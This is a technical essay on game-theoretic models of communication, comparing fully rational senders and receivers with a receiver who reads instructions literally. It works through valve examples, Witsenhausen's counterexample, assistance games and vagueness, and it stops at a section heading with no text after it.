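# Taking Instructions Literally: A Modelling Assumption and the Communication Schemes It Excludes

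## How a model gives a message its meaning

A communication game is a mathematical model of one agent telling another something. Economists, philosophers and linguists use these games to study how words and signals come to carry information, and computer scientists use related models for teams of machines and for people who work with machines. If the agents' interests conflict, a theorist has to explain why the receiver would believe a message. Even if the agents want exactly the same outcome, so that neither gains by lying, the theorist has to decide how the receiver interprets the message. One option is to assume that both agents are fully rational and that a message means whatever their matching expectations make it mean. Another is to assume that the receiver simply follows the words. The second assumption excludes many communication schemes that the first allows, some absurd and some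 useful.

### The setting

The basic model has two agents, a sender and a receiver. The sender learns the state of the world, which the receiver cannot see, and chooses a message. The receiver reads the message and takes an action. The action and the state together determine how well things turn out. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, trace the model to the philosopher David Lewis, who introduced it while studying how language can rest on convention.

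Suppose that one of four valves needs turning, each with probability 1/4. A foreman knows which one, but the worker standing at the valves does not. The foreman has to say one of four sentences, "turn valve 1" up to "turn valve 4", and the worker can then turn one valve or do nothing. The payoff is 1 for turning the right valve, −2 for turning a wrong one, and 0 for doing nothing. Foreman and worker have a shared utility, which is a single payoff function that both want to maximise. Chu and Halpern (2018) write in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* that common payoffs like this arise when agents belong to one organisation, or when a designer programs all of them towards one goal.

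A strategy is a complete rule. For the foreman it is a function σ that assigns a sentence to each state. For the worker it is a function ρ that assigns an action to each sentence, including sentences the worker never expects to hear. There are 4⁴ = 256 such rules for the foreman and 5⁴ = 625 for the worker. If u(s, a) is the payoff of action a in state s, a pair of strategies has the expected payoff

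U(σ, ρ) = ¼ · [u(1, ρ(σ(1))) + u(2, ρ(σ(2))) + u(3, ρ(σ(3))) + u(4, ρ(σ(4)))].

Each term runs from the inside out: the state determines the sentence, the sentence determines the action, and the action earns the payoff.

A best response is a strategy that does as well as any other against a given strategy of the other agent. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, if each is a best response to the other, so that neither agent can raise the shared utility by changing alone. An optimal pair has the highest shared utility that any pair can reach. Every optimal pair is an equilibrium, because if one agent could raise the shared utility by switching strategies, the original pair would not have been optimal. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) credits this result to Marschak and Radner's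 1972 work on the economics of teams. Chu and Halpern show that randomising does not help either, because the utility of a randomised strategy is a weighted average of the utilities of deterministic strategies. However, an equilibrium can be far from optimal.

The model's last assumption is that the payoff depends directly only on the state and the action, not on the choice of sentence. Economists call this cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such talk can still matter, because people respond to it and their responses change payoffs. They think some economists have concluded otherwise because they were misled by the name.

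### Twenty-four codes

The obvious plan is for the foreman to name the valve that needs turning and for the worker to turn it. This plain code earns 1 in every state, so it is an optimal pair. The foreman could instead always name the next valve along, saying "turn valve 2" when valve 1 needs turning and so on round to "turn valve 1" for valve 4, while the worker, expecting this, always turns the valve before the one named. This shifted code also earns 1 in every state. To earn 1 in every state, the foreman must use a different sentence for each valve and the worker must turn the valve that each sentence stands for. Four sentences can be matched to four valves in 4! = 24 ways, so there are 24 optimal pairs. Each is a code, an equilibrium in which messages carry information only because both sides expect that use, whatever the words ordinarily mean.

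Farrell and Rabin give a similar example with a job applicant, Sally, who tells an employer whether her ability is high or low. Both of them gain if the job fits. In one equilibrium, Sally says so in plain English. In others, she says "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, or claims low ability exactly when hers is high, and the employer interprets her words accordingly. They compare this last case to the experience of American visitors to Greece, where the word for "yes" is "ne", which can sound to them like "no".

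A code pays 1 only if both sides use the same one. When a foreman using the shifted code meets a worker who takes the words as said, the worker turns a wrong valve every time and the payoff is −2. If each side picks a code at random, independently of the other, the worker turns the right valve with probability 1/4, and the expected payoff is ¼ · 1 + ¾ · (−2) = ¼ − 3/2 = −1.25. They would do better if the worker did nothing. The average conceals how rare success is. Fix the foreman's code and let the worker's run through all 24:

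| States in which the worker turns the right valve | Number of worker's codes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | −1.25 |
| 0 | 9 | −2 |

Exactly three matches are impossible, because the fourth valve would then match too. Only one of the worker's 24 codes beats doing nothing. A worker who knew that the foreman's code was random would be right to ignore the messages. Blume (2021), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, defines the complete absence of a shared language similarly, as a situation in which every relabelling of the messages is equally likely.

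### Babbling

Not listening can also be part of an equilibrium. If the worker does nothing whatever the foreman says, the foreman's words have no effect, so any rule for choosing them is a best response, including picking a sentence at random. If the foreman does pick at random, the worker learns nothing from the sentence. Turning any given valve then has an average payoff of −1.25, so the worker's best response is to do nothing, which has a payoff of 0. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, constructs one for cheap-talk games in general, even where sender and receiver have identical interests. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, notes that with common interests a fully revealing equilibrium also exists.

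There are also equilibria in between. The foreman might name valves 1 and 2 correctly but say "turn valve 3" for both valve 3 and valve 4. When the worker hears that sentence, the two valves are equally likely, so turning valve 3 has an expected payoff of ½ − 1 = −½, and doing nothing is better. If the worker would also do nothing on hearing "turn valve 4", the foreman has no reason to start saying it. This pair has an expected payoff of ½.

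Game theorists have standard tools, called refinements, for discarding implausible equilibria, and many of these restrict what a receiver may conclude from an unexpected message. Those refinements cannot rule out babbling because, as Blume and colleagues explain, any outcome of a cheap-talk equilibrium can also arise in an equilibrium that uses every message, so that no message is unexpected. Discarding babbling because its payoff is below 1 would still leave 24 codes with the same payoff as one another.

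### The permutation argument

No criterion based on payoffs could separate those 24, and the reason is general. Streb and Torrens (2015), in *Meaningful Talk*, credit the point to the economist Joseph Farrell. Take any equilibrium (σ, ρ) and any permutation π of the messages, that is, a one-to-one relabelling of the set of messages. Let the foreman say π(m) wherever the old strategy called for m. Let the worker, on hearing a message, first undo the relabelling and then act as before. In symbols, σ′(s) = π(σ(s)) and ρ′(m) = ρ(π⁻¹(m)). Then in every state

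ρ′(σ′(s)) = ρ(π⁻¹(π(σ(s)))) = ρ(σ(s)).

The worker takes the same action as before in every state, and since messages are free the payoff is the same as well.

The new pair is also an equilibrium. Suppose the foreman had a strategy τ that did better than σ′ against ρ′. Translating its sentences back into the old labels gives the strategy π⁻¹(τ(s)), which does exactly as well against ρ as τ does against ρ′. So it would do better than σ against ρ, which contradicts the assumption that σ was a best response. The same argument works for the worker. If a rule r did better than ρ′ against σ′, the rule r(π(m)) would do better than ρ against σ. Relabelling therefore preserves both equilibrium and optimality.

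Applying the 24 permutations of the four sentences to the plain code produces all 24 codes, so "Turn valve 1" can stand for any of the four valves. Equilibrium alone does not determine what a sentence means, because nothing in the states, actions or payoffs favours one valve over the others. Blume (2022) calls messages exchangeable for this reason in a revised version of *Meaning in Communication Games*.

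The proof depends on messages being free. Allott, in *Game theory and communication*, discusses a model by Prashant Parikh in which a speaker can use a short ambiguous sentence or longer unambiguous ones that take 3 more units of effort. One equilibrium reserves the short sentence for the likelier of two meanings, and another reserves it for the less likely. If the likelier meaning has probability 0.9, the first equilibrium has an expected payoff of 9.7 and the second 7.3. Payoffs favour the natural usage here because the sentences differ in length, but the foreman's four sentences are equally long. Streb and Torrens instead subtract a tiny amount ε from the sender's payoff for misdescribing the state, and find that this eliminates babbling in their game but not a reversed code. The shifted code survives for the same reason, because a foreman who named the right valve while the worker still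 followed the shifted code would avoid losing ε but send the worker to a wrong valve.

### Two assumptions about the receiver

Predicting which valve the worker will turn therefore requires an assumption about how the two agents think. The first assumption is that each agent maximises the shared utility and holds a correct belief about the other's strategy. Formally, σ maximises U(·, ρ) and ρ maximises U(σ, ·), which is the definition of equilibrium read as a description of two rational agents. A stronger version requires the pair of strategies to be optimal. In both versions, a sentence's meaning depends on the strategies. The worker hears a sentence and works out which states would have led the foreman to say it. In the game-theoretic account that Blume describes, the resulting belief is the sentence's meaning for the worker. Under the shifted code, "turn valve 2" means that valve 1 needs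 turning.

The word "correct" matters because the assumption has both agents use the same one of the 24 codes without explaining how they came to share it. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that studying the set of equilibria leaves open how players reach an equilibrium, which one they reach, and whether they reach one at all.

The second assumption fixes the receiver's reading of each message in advance. A literal receiver responds using a map λ from messages to actions, without asking why the sender chose the message. Only the sender optimises, choosing σ to maximise U(·, λ). In the valve game, λ maps each sentence to the valve it names, so the foreman's only best response is to name the right valve. Only one of the 24 codes remains. The permutation argument no longer applies because it requires the worker to relabel along with the foreman, and this worker's reading is fixed.

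The common language λ is a reading of messages that both agents know before the game begins. Blume points out that adding such a language to the description of the game does not change the set of equilibria, since players can always ignore it. The theory therefore has to assume that somebody acts on the ordinary meaning. There are several ways to do this while keeping both agents rational, and Blume's is to have the sender start from λ and reason onwards to an equilibrium. The literal assumption uses λ without this further reasoning.

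One can also describe a literal receiver as a rational agent with a fixed belief. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a human and an AI assistant who share one utility, where the assistant can interfere with what the human observes. In the paper, a human "observes naively" if their behaviour is a best response to some assistant that does not interfere. If a thermometer reads 37 degrees, this human acts as though the temperature is 37 degrees and does not treat the number as a message from the assistant. By analogy, the literal worker best-responds to an imagined foreman who always names the right valve, whatever the real foreman does. On this description, the two assumptions differ mainly over whether the receiver's beliefs have to be true, and less over whether the receiver is rational.

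The two descriptions are compatible in the valve game, since the plain code satisfies both. They conflict when the best use of the available sentences departs from their ordinary meaning. Actual listeners seem to fit neither exactly. Farrell and Rabin think that people start from the usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

If a theory allows all 24 codes, the shifted code counts as no less reasonable than naming the valve, and two strangers have no way to avoid the −1.25 that comes from choosing codes separately. If it allows only the plain code, the worker turns the right valve, but a rule strict enough to forbid the shifted code may also forbid departures from ordinary meaning that both agents would welcome.

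## The case for two fully rational agents with one utility

Theorists who assume full rationality argue that a foreman and a worker with a shared utility should use whichever communication scheme serves it best. On this view, a modeller who rules out schemes in advance can make the two worse off but never better off. Versions of this view appear in philosophy, economics and control engineering. Since 2016, AI researchers have also used it to model people and machines that work together.

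### Meaning as a convention

David Lewis gave the philosophical version in *Convention* (1969), in answer to an old puzzle. Language looks conventional, but people cannot have agreed on their first language by talking, because they would already have needed a language to do so. Lewis replied that a convention does not require an agreement. It is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem, a situation in which people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to do this. In one of his examples, local telephone calls in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off after three minutes. If both speakers rang back, both found the line busy, and if neither did, the conversation was over. Residents fell into the habit of letting the original caller ring back.

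Roughly, a regularity is a convention in Lewis's sense if people conform to it, expect others to conform, and prefer to conform as long as the others do. All of this must be common knowledge, and there must be another regularity that could have served the same purpose.

Lewis applies this to signals with the story of Paul Revere, who waited for the sexton of a Boston church to hang one lantern if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. The sexton's strategy σ maps states to lanterns, and Revere's strategy ρ maps lanterns to actions. One lantern meant "by land" because the two strategies fitted together, and the reverse assignment would have worked equally well. On this account, the meaning of "turn valve 1" is conventional because the valve game has 24 equally good codes. According to Lewis, people come to hold correct beliefs about each other's strategies mostly through precedent,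 so a worker who has heard "turn valve 2" a hundred times has good evidence of what the foreman will mean by it tomorrow.

### The best joint rules

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner asked how well such agents can do. They defined a team as a group of people who share one payoff function but see different things and control different actions. Team theorists look for the best combination of decision rules and use it to calculate how much a better source of information, or another channel between members, would be worth. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, use the theory's terms, calling an equilibrium "person-by-person optimal" and an optimal pair "team optimal".

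Suppose that the foreman, instead of speaking, has to light one of two lamps, labelled 1 and 2. A literal worker turns the valve whose number lights up. This works for valves 1 and 2, but when valve 3 or 4 needs turning, the foreman still has to light a lamp, and the worker turns the wrong valve. The expected payoff is ¼ · (1 + 1 − 2 − 2) = −½. In an optimal pair, the foreman lights lamp 1 for valve 1 and lamp 2 for everything else, and the worker does nothing when lamp 2 comes on, which gives an expected payoff of ¼. A third lamp would raise the best payoff to ½ and a fourth would raise it to 1, so the fourth lamp adds twice as much as the third.

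No restriction on the receiver can improve on an optimal pair. If λ is the literal reading, then

max over σ of U(σ, λ) ≤ max over σ and ρ of U(σ, ρ),

because λ is one of the rules ρ that the right-hand side considers. The same holds for any other set of permitted rules. Where literal reading is the best policy, as it is with four sentences, one of the optimal pairs already uses it. The inequality does presuppose that both agents play their parts in the same optimal pair.

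The same calculation covers hints, shortcuts and context, which a literal theory would have to write into λ one at a time. Suppose valve 3 needs turning nine times in ten, the other three valves share the remaining probability, and the foreman can either whistle or stay silent. In one optimal pair, silence means "turn valve 3" and a whistle means "leave the valves alone", for an expected payoff of 0.9. If valve 1 becomes the one that usually needs turning next week, silence will mean "turn valve 1". Nobody has to add a rule about silence, because the worker's best action after each signal depends on the probabilities and the payoffs.

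### A reward that only one side knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues brought this framework to AI in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They were responding to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers which reward the behaviour maximises. The standard method assumes that the person acts as though nobody were learning from them. They point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are.

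Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. The game begins with a random draw of a state of the world and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human sees θ, and the robot knows only how likely each value is. At every step, both players see the state, act, and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the two actions. The reward function contains no bonus for teaching or learning, but both can still appear in the solutions because a robot that knows more about θ can increase the pair's reward.

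In one of their examples, a human wants paperclips and staples, valuing each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot would infer that staples matter more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, those two items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

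In the best equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Because θ seldom falls in that range, the expected total is only slightly higher than when the human ignores the robot, about 69.3 instead of 69.

Signalling matters much more in a cooking task that Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues solved in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes) and cannot tell the robot which. On each turn, the human and the robot can each add one ingredient or do nothing. A human who ignores the robot's uncertainty may start with meat or bread for either dish, so the robot can't infer which one to make. In the optimal pair, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich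 waits. Waiting makes no progress on the sandwich, but it lets the robot rule out soup, because a human who wanted soup would have added tomatoes. Across versions of the task with different numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while the pair that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) simulates a similar kitchen with four recipes and humans who do not always choose the best action. Their choices follow the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected payoff and a higher β means fewer mistakes. At β = 5, the human and robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the human chose actions with the robot's inferences in mind and the robot expected this, compared with 46% for ordinary inverse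 reinforcement learning. At β = 1, where the human's choices are very noisy, the rates were 29% and 24%. The advantage therefore depends on the human being fairly competent as well as on the robot interpreting the human correctly.

Fisac and colleagues also point out that an optimal pair of strategies avoids an infinite regress, in which the robot needs a belief about the human's goal, the human needs a belief about that belief, and so on. If both agents are rational and can coordinate before the game starts, they can compute the pair once and follow it.

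### When the action is the only message

In the kitchen, the robot at least sees exactly what the human does. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem in which the agents' only channel is the quantity they are trying to control. It has two stages:

- **Stage one.** Chance draws a number x₀ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and adds u₁ to it, which costs k²u₁². The result is x₁ = x₀ + u₁.
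- **Stage two.** The second controller sees only y, which is x₁ plus random noise with standard deviation 1, and subtracts u₂ at no cost. The remainder is x₂ = x₁ − u₂, and it costs x₂².

Together they want to minimise the expected total

J = E[k²u₁² + x₂²].

The first controller has accurate observations but is penalized for acting. The second can act without penalty, but its observations are poor. When a single controller remembers everything, problems of this type have linear solutions, in which each action is a fixed multiple of what the controller has observed. Witsenhausen showed that the best solution need not be linear when the information is split between two controllers.

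The standard test case has k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first controller uses a linear rule x₁ = αx₀, the second controller's best response is linear too, and the cost is

J(α) = (1 − α)² + 25α² / (1 + 25α²).

The minimum is exactly 0.96. The first controller can reach it by barely acting (α ≈ 0.96) or by cancelling almost the whole number (α ≈ 0.04). Doing nothing in stage one gives 25/26, or about 0.962, so the best linear rule is only slightly better than doing nothing.

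Witsenhausen's alternative moved every positive x₀ to 5 and every negative x₀ to −5. The second controller then has to distinguish only two values, ten noise standard deviations apart, and can remove almost all of x₁. Later researchers used more levels so that the first controller could move each number a shorter distance. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, found a staircase of slightly sloping steps with a cost of 0.16692462.

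| First controller's rule | Stage one | Stage two | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Two levels, 5 and −5 | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Staircase of Kron and colleagues | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |

Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, reports that a 2017 algorithm achieved an even lower cost. The best known nonlinear rules therefore have less than a fifth of the cost of the best linear rule.

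One earlier staircase had levels at 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. A first controller who sees 5.8 incurs a penalty by moving it up to about 6.5, further from zero, the target for both controllers. The move makes sense only as a signal, since the second controller can recognise 6.5 through the noise and subtract it.

Restricting the receiver raises the expected cost considerably here. Suppose the second controller has to use a linear rule u₂ = by. Given x₀, the expected cost is k²(x₁ − x₀)² + (1 − b)²x₁² + b². The first controller minimises this by choosing x₁ = k²x₀ / (k² + (1 − b)²), a fixed multiple of x₀. A staircase is then no longer optimal, and the expected cost returns to at least 0.96.

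Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue that the core difficulty remains even if a separate channel is added between the controllers. This addresses the obvious objection that real controllers could just talk to each other. They also found that, in variants with bounded noise, rules that round to fixed levels can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

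The standard parameters don't seem to be unusual in this respect either. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) proved where linear rules stop being optimal. At σ = 5, their formula puts the boundary at k ≈ 1.98, about ten times the standard value. Below it, every optimal rule for the first controller is nonlinear. None of these optimal rules is "tame", a technical condition that every finite staircase and every formula built from polynomials and exponentials satisfies. All the staircases researchers have computed are therefore approximations, although the theorem leaves open how close an approximation can come.

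### The objection from cost

A critic can reasonably doubt that agents find optimal pairs in richer settings when the problem is this hard with two controllers and one number. Bernstein and colleagues made this doubt precise in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), which studies agents who share a reward and act over several steps, each seeing only part of the situation. Deciding whether some set of strategies reaches a given payoff is NEXP-complete in these problems, even with two agents.

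NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. Researchers have proved that no algorithm can solve all cases of a NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time, whereas the same claim about NP-complete problems is still a conjecture.

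The difficulty comes from the number of strategies. An agent who acts ten times and makes one of two observations between actions can face 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different histories. With two possible actions after each history, that agent alone has 2¹⁰²³ strategies, a number with 308 digits.

Even approximately optimal strategies can be hard to find. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) considers versions in which x₀ is equally likely to be any of n integers and the noise any of at most n² integers. For any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find strategies guaranteed to cost at most n^(2−ε) times the optimum. This is a worst-case result, however. For the standard problem with normal noise, Kron and colleagues reached a cost of 0.167 by alternately fixing each controller's rule and computing the other's best response. They began at k = 3, where the first controller hardly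 acts, and lowered k in steps to 0.2.

Defenders of assistance games have a more specific reply. In these games, unlike in general decentralised problems, the only private information is the human's knowledge of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-agent problem into a problem for one imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both agents see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that says what to do for each possible θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent acting under uncertainty about the state. Each hidden state pairs a world state with a value of θ, so the number of hidden states is just the product of the two counts. The coordinator also needn't remember whole histories, because the current state and the robot's belief about θ are enough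 to act optimally.

The catch is that the coordinator has a huge number of options. If the human has |A_H| actions and θ has |Θ| possible values, there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules to choose from at every step, and each can be combined with any of the robot's |A_R| actions. Malik and colleagues remove this factor. The human knows everything about the current situation, so for any plan of the robot's one can work out the human's best action directly, without listing all the rules. Let σ be such a plan, which starts with the action a_R and continues with the plan v(a_H) if the human does a_H. Its value in state s, where s now includes θ, is

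α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Σ_s′ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_v(a_H)(s′).

Here T is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum over a_H takes the place of the search through the human's rules, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting strategy is still optimal. They timed both methods on the cooking task with two ingredients, where each agent has three actions per turn:

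| Recipes | Coordinator's options per step | Standard method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

This answers only part of the objection. Fisac and colleagues note that POMDPs are themselves PSPACE-complete, which probably also rules out fast algorithms for the general case. The shortcut also requires a human who sees everything relevant, so it does not carry over directly to games in which the robot makes private observations. A defender can make a weaker claim, that the optimal pair is a standard for judging communication schemes and agents need not compute it themselves. That is a sensible use, but the model then no longer predicts what the worker will do on hearing a sentence.

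### The objection from vagueness

The economist Barton Lipman raised a different problem in *Why Is Language Vague?* (2009). He argues that if speakers and listeners were rational agents with a shared utility, their words would have sharp boundaries, but most words do not. Vagueness differs from lack of detail. "Taller than 180 centimetres" doesn't specify a person's exact height but has an exact boundary, whereas "tall" has borderline cases that speakers classify differently from one occasion to the next.

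A variant of the valve example shows how vagueness can increase the expected loss. One valve needs opening by some fraction s of a full turn, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the foreman can say only "a little" or "a lot". The loss is the square of the worker's error. In the best scheme, the foreman says "a little" below ½ and "a lot" above it, and the worker opens the valve by ¼ or ¾. The expected loss is 1/48, or about 0.021. If the foreman is vague and instead picks a sentence at random whenever s lies between ¼ and ¾, the expected loss is 37/768, or about 0.048, even if the worker adjusts as well as possible. Randomising never helps agents who share a utility, and here it more than doubles their expected loss. Lipman finds it hard to believe that such a loss has persisted in every human language for thousands of years.

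One reply, that context makes words more precise, explains only some of the variation. "Tall" has one boundary for jockeys and another for basketball players, so someone who does not know which group is being discussed will find the word vaguer than the speakers do. But people who know they are discussing basketball players still meet borderline cases.

A better reply is that a little vagueness costs very little. If the foreman picks at random only when s lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the expected loss is about 0.022, just 6% above the minimum. Near the boundary the two sentences lead to almost equally good results, so there is little to gain from choosing carefully. The Boltzmann model that Fisac and colleagues use for the human would predict blurred boundaries for this reason. If the worker opens the valve by ¼ or ¾, the payoffs of the two sentences differ by s − ½, and the probability that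 the foreman says "a lot" is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(s − ½))).

With β = 20, this is 50% at s = 0.5, 88% at 0.6 and over 99.9% at 0.9, which looks much like how people use a vague word. But a foreman who chooses this way is only approximately rational, so this reply keeps the shared utility but relaxes the assumption of full rationality. Lipman concluded that explaining vagueness would require a theory of bounded rationality.

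## The case for a receiver who follows instructions literally

A very simple way to limit the receiver's rationality is to have the worker apply a fixed reading λ to every message, whatever the foreman's habits are. This makes the foreman's problem much easier and rules out the arbitrary codes, but it also rules out some useful ones.

### One person chooses

Fix λ, and write p(s) for the probability of state s. The expected payoff of the foreman's strategy is then

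U(σ, λ) = Σ_s p(s) · u(s, λ(σ(s))).

The foreman's message in each state affects only that state's term, so the foreman can maximise the sum by choosing, in each state s, a message m that maximises u(s, λ(m)).

The foreman faces an ordinary one-person decision. He or she has to know the state, the payoffs and λ, but not how likely each state is. The foreman also doesn't need a belief about what the worker expects, because the worker's expectations do not affect λ. In the first valve game, the foreman compares four sentences in each of four states, which takes 16 calculations. A brute-force search for an optimal pair of strategies would have to check 256 × 625 = 160,000 pairs.

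The permutation argument requires the worker to undo the relabelling, which a literal worker does not do. If the foreman says π(m) wherever the plain code called for m, a literal worker's action changes from λ(m) to λ(π(m)), so the worker turns the right valve only in the states whose sentence π leaves unchanged. As with the mismatched codes earlier, the payoff is 1 if π changes nothing and at most −0.5 otherwise, so only the plain code still earns 1. Because the worker's reading is fixed, the foreman knows how each sentence will be interpreted. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes the opposite case, in which a sender who has no clue how the receiver will interpret two signals is indifferent between the two ways of using them.

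Some relabellings are still possible. If λ assigns the same action to "turn valve 1" and "open valve 1", the foreman can swap the two sentences. The swap is harmless because the worker does the same thing either way.

The derivation does not require λ to be the ordinary meaning of the words. Suppose that, according to a notice on the wall, "turn valve 2" means valve 1, "turn valve 3" means valve 2, and so on, with "turn valve 1" meaning the last valve. If the worker always followed the notice, the foreman's only best response would be to use this shifted code. Ordinary meaning has the practical advantage that two strangers already know it.

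A complete λ also has to cover instructions that the worker cannot carry out. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) defines a literal listener who takes the action an instruction names or, if that action is unavailable, picks an available one at random. If told to "turn valve 5", such a worker would choose at random among turning each of the four valves and doing nothing, for an expected payoff of (1 − 2 − 2 − 2 + 0)/5 = −1. A worker who did nothing after an impossible instruction would get 0 instead.

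The same paper also has a literal listener for descriptions, which give information about rewards instead of naming an action. This listener rules out every hypothesis about the rewards that is inconsistent with the description, then chooses an action based on those that remain. Literal listeners can therefore reason a good deal about the world, but they don't consider why the speaker chose those words.

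### When a literal reading wastes information

In the first valve game, the foreman had a sentence for every valve, so the plain code was optimal. Now suppose the valves and payoffs are the same, but the foreman has only "turn valve 1" and "turn valve 2", and can say either one early or late in the shift, or stay silent. A literal worker turns the named valve no matter when the foreman speaks, and does nothing if the foreman is silent.

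A plain foreman names valve 1 or 2 when one of those needs turning and otherwise says nothing. With a literal worker, the expected payoff is ¼ · (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = ½.

The foreman and the worker could do better with a code in which "late" means "add two". The foreman says "turn valve 1" late in the shift when valve 3 needs turning, and "turn valve 2" late when valve 4 does. If the worker knows the code, the payoff is 1. A literal worker still turns the right valve when valve 1 or 2 needs turning, but turns the wrong one in the other two states, so the payoff is ¼ · (1 + 1 − 2 − 2) = −½.

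The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a plain foreman instructs a worker who adds two to every late instruction, and the foreman speaks early half the time and late half the time for reasons unconnected with the valves. In states 1 and 2 the worker is right half the time. The average payoff there is −½, so the overall payoff is −¼.

| | Literal worker | Worker who adds two when the foreman is late |
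|---|---|---|
| Plain foreman | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Foreman who uses the timing code | −0.5 | 1 |

Plain speech with a literal worker is an equilibrium here, even if each side can switch to any other strategy. When valve 3 or 4 needs turning, any sentence would send a literal worker to a wrong valve, so the foreman's best choice is silence. The foreman says "turn valve 1" only when that valve needs turning, so the worker's best response is to turn it, early or late. After silence, valves 3 and 4 are equally likely to need turning, so the worker's best response is to do nothing, as it was when one sentence covered both valves.

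A literal worker can therefore be fully rational and have correct beliefs. The assumption selects one equilibrium, which in this game is inefficient. To reach the better equilibrium, the foreman and worker have to change together, because either would lower the payoff by changing alone. They would also have to settle on the same code. The foreman can give each valve its own message in 5 · 4 · 3 · 2 = 120 ways, or in six ways if the early sentences must keep their ordinary meaning. Whether the foreman should risk the timing code depends on how likely the worker is to know it.

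The agreement between literalness and rationality depends on the foreman's freedom to say nothing. In the earlier example with two lamps, the foreman had to light one of them even when valve 3 or 4 needed turning. Whichever lamps the foreman uses for those valves, a literal worker turns the right valve only half the time overall. But turning a valve is worthwhile only if it is right with probability at least 2/3, since p − 2(1 − p) ≥ 0 requires p ≥ 2/3. At least one lamp must fall short of that, so a rational worker would ignore it, and a literal worker makes a mistake by following it.

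### Workers who know less than the foreman

A literal worker needs to know only λ, while the timing code requires a worker who knows a lot more. To work out what a late "turn valve 1" means, the worker needs to know the foreman's strategy. To check that acting on it is sensible, the worker also needs to know the payoffs and the odds for each valve.

The economist Irene Valsecchi makes a related argument in *A Role for Instructions* (2005), working within team theory, the framework of Marschak and Radner. She argues that instructions can bridge differences in what people know because, unlike other communication, they do not require mutual understanding between sender and receiver. This follows Herbert Simon's idea that an instruction serves as a premise for the receiver's further decisions.

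Valsecchi (2014), in *Distributed expertise and instructions*, distinguishes two kinds of expertise that team members need to compute optimal rules. Forecasting expertise concerns the random quantities that affect the team's payoff, and organisational expertise concerns the relevant characteristics of the other members. If everyone has both in full, an order only passes on information about the state, so the foreman might as well describe the problem and let the worker decide. Members with less expertise can take a report of what the sender is doing as given and build it into their own decision rules. The report gives them information they could not have decoded themselves, so the team needs less expertise.

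For example, if a foreman says, "I am closing the main valve at noon," a worker who takes this as a fixed fact can plan the afternoon without knowing the reason for the decision. Valsecchi's receivers still calculate their own best actions from such facts, so they are more capable than a worker who just carries out orders. The argument supports taking the instruction itself literally, mainly in teams whose members differ in what they understand.

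Other economists include literal receivers without assuming that all receivers are literal. In Chen's *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (2011), the receiver may be strategic, or may be naive and follow messages as if they were truthful. *Communication frictions and equilibrium pragmatics* likewise has rational receivers, who can make the equilibrium's inferences, and naive receivers, who rely on semantic meaning.

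### Programs that run as written

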